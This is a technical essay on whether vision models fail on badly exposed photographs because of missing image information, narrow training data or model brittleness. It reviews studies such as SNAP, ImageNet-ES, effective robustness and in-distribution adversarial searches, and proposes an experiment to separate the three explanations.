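Auto exposure can also protect a model from changes in light by keeping new images about as bright as its training images. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, seems to have observed this with a robot arm. Four control networks had learned to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket from the same 50 demonstrations. Each made ten attempts at about 520 lux and ten at about 45 lux, a drop of three and a half stops.

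The networks succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in dim light. With so few attempts, the effect of dim light on the success rate could plausibly range from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19. The results were probably similar because the cameras compensated for most of the lost light. In the recorded video, average pixel values were 3% lower in dim light for the fixed camera and 19% lower for the camera on the arm's wrist. Allowing for the gamma curve, Cowling estimates that the fixed camera compensated for about 97% of the drop in light, measured in stops, and the wrist camera for about 80%.

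Both cameras were on automatic exposure and white balance when Cowling checked them after the trials. He infers that these settings offset the darkness, but he ran no trials with a fixed exposure for comparison. The dim trials also took place on a different day, under screened daylight instead of lamps. The networks received hardly any dark pictures, so the result does not show that they can handle them. Repeating the trials with the exposure locked at the setting used for the demonstrations would test both his explanation and how well the networks handle dark pictures.

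## Missing information, biased data or a brittle model

If Cowling repeated his dim trials with the exposure locked and the robot arm began to miss the ball, the cause would still be unclear. The dark video might no longer show the ball. The 50 demonstrations might have included too few dark frames. Or the networks might be unreliable even on the kind of frame they had trained on. Each explanation has its own test:

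- Information is missing if no observer, human or machine, can answer from the pixels.
- The training data are at fault if the same model succeeds after training on more varied captures.
- The model is brittle if it still fails under conditions that its training data cover amply, although the pixels contain the answer.

One loss can have all three causes. Let a be a model's accuracy on dark pictures, a* the accuracy of the same model after ample training on dark pictures, and b the accuracy of the best possible observer. The model's errors then split into

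1 − a = (a* − a) + (b − a*) + (1 − b)

If, for example, a were 50%, a* 75% and b 85%, biased data would account for 25 points, brittleness for 10 and missing information for 15. The brittleness term also includes mistakes that the model makes at any exposure, so it should be compared with the same term for normally exposed pictures.

The value of b is the hardest to find because even if a hundred observers fail, a better one might still succeed. But if any observer answers correctly more often than luck would explain, the information must be there.

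Afifi and Brown's retraining experiment suggests that sensitivity to colour casts comes from the training data. The cause of sensitivity to exposure is harder to identify because a large change in exposure can also destroy information in the image.

### The usual argument and its gap

The usual argument is that models fail on badly exposed pictures because their training data contains too few of them. Its premises are that photographs in common datasets cluster around ordinary, mostly automatic settings, according to the Exif audits, and that models are most accurate on well-exposed pictures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos reason in roughly this way when they conclude that systems using pretrained classification networks inherit the networks' capture biases.

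In 2019, Tsotsos and colleagues more cautiously suggested that a model's performance might depend on how well the camera settings in the test set match those in the training set, and said this needed further verification. Their COCO bin test could not verify it because too few photographs had the rare settings.

The argument has a gap, because well-exposed photographs also contain the most information. They have little clipping, and most of the scene is well above the noise. In the earlier gamma example, a cup with a pixel value of 60 lies on a cloth with a value of 117. Five stops less light lowers these values to 12 and 24, leaving 12 levels for shading that previously had 57. A model with perfectly balanced training data would probably still do best at normal exposure. Both explanations therefore predict a curve that peaks in the middle, so finding one doesn't distinguish between them.

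A better test would train the model on pictures concentrated at a different exposure and check whether the peak moves. Liu and colleagues came close to this test with simulated city scenes. They found that similarity to the training images mattered for gamma, but image quality mattered more for exposure.

### People and models on the same photographs

Testing human viewers is one way to find out what a photograph still shows. Kotseruba and Tsotsos showed 43 people 200 SNAP photographs each, 8600 different images in all, spread evenly over object categories and capture conditions. Participants sat in a dark room, 60 cm from a calibrated screen. They saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a mask for 200 milliseconds, and then answered a question with no time limit.

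The questions were about what kind of object was in the picture or how many objects there were, and each had an open-ended and a multiple-choice form. Every participant answered one form of each question and saw each of SNAP's 100 scenes twice, at exposures at least four stops apart. Thirteen vision-language models answered the same questions.

People averaged 66% and peaked at 89%, at one stop brighter than normal. The best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 77%, followed by DeepSeek-VL-7B at 74% and VILA1.5-7B at 68%. All three peaked between 77% and 80%. Qwen2-VL-7B's average was within three points of its peak, so bad exposure lowered its score very little on average.

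Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute the low human average mainly to pictures more than three stops too dark, on which people did no better than chance, but this may not be the whole explanation. Guessing would give 25% on the four-option counting question and 9% on the 11-option naming question. If guessing gives about 12% over all four questions, and people scored 89% on the other pictures, the very dark ones would have to make up 30% of the test to lower the average to 66%. If the exposure offsets run from −5 to +8 and have equal weight, only two of the 14, or 14%, are that dark. People therefore probably lost some accuracy at other exposures too, unless the test contained an unusually large share of dark pictures.

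People stayed accurate on overexposed pictures and did better than nearly all the models. Since people could answer from these pictures, missing information can't explain the models' additional errors. The remaining explanations are biased training data and a brittle model.

The models' lower peak, by contrast, occurs on well-exposed pictures. Four models beat the human peak of 98.3% on the multiple-choice naming question, so their overall deficit must come from counting or from open-ended questions, and neither is a problem of exposure. The scoring may also have contributed, because it counted a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. But DeepSeek-VL-7B and VILA hardly ever broke the format, so the scoring can't explain much of their deficit.

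### Why human failure does not prove that information is missing

People did no better than chance on the darkest pictures, but CLIP ConvNeXt-XXL named the objects correctly in over 70% of the nearly black ones at −5. A bias toward one label can't explain this, because SNAP has ten categories and giving every dark picture the same label would be right for only one category. Most of these photographs must still contain enough information to identify the objects, even though people couldn't see it.

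The screen is part of the reason. At normal exposure, a screen with a gamma of 2.2 shows the cup at 4% of the brightness of white and the cloth at 18%. Five stops darker, they appear at about 0.12% and 0.55%. A typical LCD with a contrast ratio of 1000 to 1 also leaks about 0.1% of white even where the picture is black, so the cup and the cloth may both look black to a person. A model receives the pixel values 12 and 24, and its first layer can amplify the difference. A person could do something similar by brightening the file in an editor, but the participants could not.

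The short viewing time also limits the comparison. Kotseruba and Tsotsos chose it to suppress the feedback processing that the brain adds after a first glance, because most of the models work in a single forward pass. This makes the comparison between people and models fairer, but it makes human performance a worse measure of what information the pixels contain. In 200 milliseconds, people hardly have time to move their eyes from one object to the next, which makes counting harder. Eyes also take minutes to adapt fully to darkness, and the random order mixed dark pictures with bright ones. The paper describes the mask as noise in the main text but as white in the appendix. If it was white, it would have disturbed adaptation further.

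Also, only one person viewed each photograph, so a wrong answer may have been a lapse. The human scores are therefore a lower limit on how well people could do on these photographs.

In ImageNet-ES too, Baek and colleagues found that some pictures taken at the camera settings where models were least accurate were easier for people to interpret than some taken at the settings where models were most accurate.

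Comparing models can also limit how many errors missing information can explain. Across the 27 manual settings of ImageNet-ES, DINOv2-g was right on 79.6% of the captures and ResNet-50 on 50.2%, so DINOv2-g was right and ResNet-50 wrong on at least 29.4%. These captures make up at least 59% of ResNet-50's errors. Apart from a few that DINOv2-g may have guessed by luck, they contained enough information to classify, so missing information can't have caused those errors.

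### Training on varied captures

Baek and colleagues also tested whether different training data would help. They had further trained ResNet-50 on 1000 pictures at each level of digital alteration, and they repeated this with half of the pictures replaced by photographs from the validation set of ImageNet-ES. They used a measure of image similarity to exclude photographs too distorted to identify. The table gives accuracy on the test set of ImageNet-ES and on ImageNet-C.

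| Digital alterations in training | ImageNet-ES, originals only | ImageNet-ES, half recaptured | ImageNet-C, originals only | ImageNet-C, half recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops, resizing and flips | 49.6% | 55.8% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| Also basic colour changes | 50.4% | 54.5% | 51.7% | 51.4% |
| Also DeepAugment and AugMix | 49.1% | 53.7% | 57.4% | 57.9% |

The recaptured pictures raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 4.1 to 6.2 points. Accuracy on ImageNet-C changed by less than a point, rising in two cases and falling in the third. Baek and colleagues report better robustness on both benchmarks, but the ImageNet-C changes could easily be chance, since the table appears to give one training run per row. The model with the heaviest digital alterations also lost 1.5 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures when half of its training pictures were recaptures.

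The experiment controls for some explanations other than better coverage. The recaptures replaced other pictures, so the training set didn't grow. The digital alterations alone changed accuracy on ImageNet-ES by less than a point, so adding variety of just any kind isn't enough. Memorising exact combinations of settings can't explain the gain either, because the test captures used different ones. ISO values, for instance, were 200, 800, 3200 and 12,800 in training and 250, 2000 and 16,000 in testing.

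However, the training and test captures come from the same studio, where a camera photographed a screen. The model may have learned to cope with the look of a photographed screen rather than with unusual exposures. A researcher could test this by training another copy on the same number of recaptures, all taken at a setting that gives normal brightness. If that copy improved just as much, the range of exposures in the training data would not explain the improvement.

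The gain is also small compared with the original loss. Without recaptures or colour changes, the model scored 85.8% on ImageNet pictures and 49.6% on ImageNet-ES, a gap of 36.2 points. With recaptures, the gap was 30.2 points, about a sixth smaller. The remaining gap isn't necessarily due to brittleness or missing information, because the recaptures covered only about 500 pictures, while ResNet-50 had first trained on more than one million. Feng and Zhou further trained a detector on 59,628 driving frames, which more than doubled its average precision in low light.

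### Larger models and effective robustness

Large models trained on huge collections of images tolerate bad exposure best, but this doesn't establish the data explanation. The best classifiers in SNAP were both large and trained on many images, so the comparison can't separate the effect of model size from that of the number or variety of images. A generally better classifier will also do better on difficult pictures, even if it has no special tolerance for bad exposure.

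*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that removes this general advantage. In the paper's example, one model scores 80% on a standard test and 75% on a changed one, while a second scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the changed test, but its score dropped by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

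Their measure, effective robustness, is the accuracy on the changed test beyond what the standard accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed test. To get the function β, Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and then fit a line to the results of ordinary models. A model on the line has a ρ of zero, however accurate it is.

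The published scores for ImageNet-ES allow a rough calculation that Baek and colleagues did not make. Six of their models trained only on the standard ImageNet collection, with no special training for robustness. A line through these six gives the expected accuracies in the table:

| Model | Original files | 27 settings | Expected from the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 66.2% | 58.2% | +8.0 |
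| OpenCLIP-b | 94.3% | 71.0% | 73.9% | −2.9 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7% | 77.6% | 75.2% | +2.4 |
| DINOv2-b | 93.6% | 73.9% | 71.7% | +2.2 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 79.6% | 75.2% | +4.4 |

OpenCLIP-b was 21 points more accurate than ResNet-50 across the 27 settings, but its accuracy on the original files predicts an even larger lead. The line also predicts most of the lead for the other three large models. However, six models are too few for a firm baseline. They range from 4 points below the line to 8 points above it, with EfficientNet-B3 the highest, and the large models lie beyond the range that the line covers. The calculation shows that the raw scores are poor evidence that huge training sets give extra tolerance for exposure, but it doesn't rule out that they do.

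Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions. Only larger and more varied training sets improved effective robustness on several kinds of natural change, and the benefit was uneven. On a repeat collection of the ImageNet test set, models trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures from Google's private collection scored −0.23. Training on fewer pictures of the same kind, down to 1/32 of the ImageNet training set, lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

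Other researchers have tried to separate the effects of data variety and quantity in models like CLIP. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness, including training-set size and learning from captions. They found that the main cause was the more diverse training distribution, and the others contributed little or nothing. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) also found that changing the source of the training images changes effective robustness. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that the choice of training images strongly affected CLIP's effective robustness on sketches and other artistic styles, but hardly affected it on natural photographs.

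These results make it plausible that variety in exposure matters more than the number of pictures. The studies did not test this directly, because they varied artistic style or how a collection was assembled, not shutter time or ISO.

The measure can also mislead when models were trained on different datasets. According to *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), models trained on Flickr pictures from YFCC look more robust than ImageNet models when the standard test comes from ImageNet, but less robust when it comes from YFCC. This could partly explain the positive values for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP-h. For exposure, a better standard test would be the same scenes at normal exposure, which SNAP already contains.

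### Failures inside the training distribution

Evidence of brittleness has to come from changes that preserve the information and that the training data cover, such as small shifts in position. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six networks on 1000 pictures, in one version by placing each picture at slightly different positions in a larger frame. The networks' outputs often changed even though every original pixel was still there. *Lost in Translation* (2024) gives an example in which both DINOv2 and OpenCLIP respond inconsistently to a one-pixel shift, so training on an enormous collection evidently doesn't remove this weakness. The inconsistent outputs for equally bright SNAP pictures may be a similar problem, but those pictures also differ in noise and depth of field.

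Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, looked for such failures under changes of viewpoint and lighting. They rendered about half a million pictures of 3D objects from 11 categories, 1000 per object. The camera's position, direction, rotation and field of view varied evenly over fixed ranges, as did the position, size and colour of one to four lights. The test pictures came from the same distribution, so the training data had no capture bias relative to the test data.

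The networks still made many mistakes, and Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the camera and lighting conditions where these occurred. They then searched for errors close to correct answers:

1. The search starts from a picture that the network classifies correctly.
2. It makes small random changes to the camera or the lights, within the ranges used in training, and renders the new pictures.
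3. If the network gets any of these wrong, the search stops.
4. Otherwise, it keeps the changes that most reduced the network's confidence in the right label, and uses them to guide the next round, for up to 15 rounds.

The table gives the share of searches that found an error, along with each network's ordinary accuracy on new pictures of the training objects.

| Network | Accuracy | Errors found by moving the camera | Errors found by changing the lights |
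|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |

The changes were small. For ResNet18, they averaged 1.83% of the available range for the camera and 6.52% for the lights. These percentages measure how easily a deliberate search finds an error, rather than how often errors would occur in ordinary camera use. Each percentage comes from 20 starting pictures, with ten repeats.

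Low accuracy also makes errors easier to find. ViT is wrong on 42% of random pictures, so a search that tries many new pictures has a good chance of finding one that ViT gets wrong. The three least accurate networks have the highest rates in both columns. A network with 99% accuracy and the same rates would be stronger evidence of brittleness.

The training data covered these conditions evenly but not densely. Ten numbers describe the camera, so a grid with only two values for each would need 2¹⁰ = 1024 pictures, more than the 1000 available for each object. Each light adds 11 more numbers. It is therefore debatable whether the coverage was ample.

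The evidence is also only indirectly relevant to exposure, because Madan and colleagues varied the colour and intensity of the lights but kept the objects well lit, and did not vary shutter time, ISO or sensor noise.

### Is brittleness just a shortage of data?

One objection is that no failure is due to brittleness. A model learns everything from its training data, so any failure on a readable picture could mean that it needed more pictures of that kind. Ample coverage would then mean only enough coverage for the model to succeed.

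A simpler experiment by Madan and colleagues gives this objection some support. They trained small networks to separate two groups of points. Every coordinate lay between −10 and 10 in one group and between 20 and 40 in the other, so any single coordinate identified the group. The networks were more than 99% accurate on new points, but with training sets of ordinary size, the search found an error near almost every correctly classified point. With far more data, such errors became rare. Increasing the number of coordinates from 20 to 100 raised the amount of data needed almost 100-fold, and with 500 coordinates, even 10 million points were not enough.

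In the same experiment, Madan and colleagues took a robust network, trained on 100,000 points with 20 coordinates, and changed one part of its training at a time. When they drew a new training set of the same size, the search found a nearby error for 8% of the correctly classified points on average. When they kept the original data but started from different random weights, it found one for 99%. The same data therefore produced both a robust network and a fragile one, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation.

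Brittleness is best treated as a property of a training method with a given amount of data. If accuracy on new dark pictures keeps rising as a researcher adds dark pictures to the training set, more data is a practical remedy. If accuracy levels off well below what another observer can achieve on the same pictures, the method needs to change. Accuracy might rise again with a billion more pictures, but a developer who can't collect them still has to change the method.

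Greater consistency isn't enough by itself, however. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist deliberate pixel changes on neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. The networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset. But the training lowered accuracy on the most difficult frames by an average of 8.5 points compared with ordinary ResNet-50 models. The networks' accuracy dropped less between the easy and the difficult frames mainly because it was lower on the easy ones.

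### An experiment to separate the explanations

No published experiment varies the training data, the exposure and the observer together. Such an experiment could begin by photographing real, still objects at exposures from about six stops too dark to six stops too bright, saving a raw file and a JPEG of every shot. Training and testing would use different scenes, so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering a scene from a brighter picture.

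The researcher would then train several copies of one model on the same scenes and the same number of pictures, changing only the mix of exposures. An ordinary mix would consist mostly of normal exposures, an even mix would give each exposure equal weight, and a dark mix would centre on four stops of underexposure. Most existing comparisons lack the dark mix. Familiarity matters if the model's best exposure moves towards the dark, but the information in the picture matters more if the best exposure stays near normal. Each mix would need several runs with different starting weights, because a single network may be robust or fragile by chance.

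People would view the test pictures for as long as they liked and could brighten them or raise their contrast. Several people would judge each picture, and nobody would see the same scene at two exposures. For pictures four stops too dark, the main outcomes would be:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No person or model can answer, even from the raw file | The sensor did not record enough information |
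| People or models can answer from the raw file but not from the JPEG | Processing removed the information |
| The model fails after the ordinary mix but succeeds after the even or dark mix | The training data were too narrow |
| The model fails after every mix, but people or another model can answer from the JPEG | The model is brittle with this amount of data |

A real experiment would probably give a mixture of these results, and the earlier formula would divide the errors between them. The result on raw files would still depend on the observers, since models trained on JPEGs may do badly on raw files until they are trained on those too.

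Photographing a scene would be much quicker than it was for SNAP, because two shots at each of 13 exposures make only 26 photographs. A thousand scenes would give 26,000 photographs, enough to further train an existing model but not to train a large one from scratch. For a larger training set, the researcher could darken raw files in software and add the right photon and read noise, as Feng and Zhou did with converted video frames. At least one training mix should still contain real dark photographs, because flaws in the simulation might cause a model trained only on simulated ones to fail on the real test pictures.
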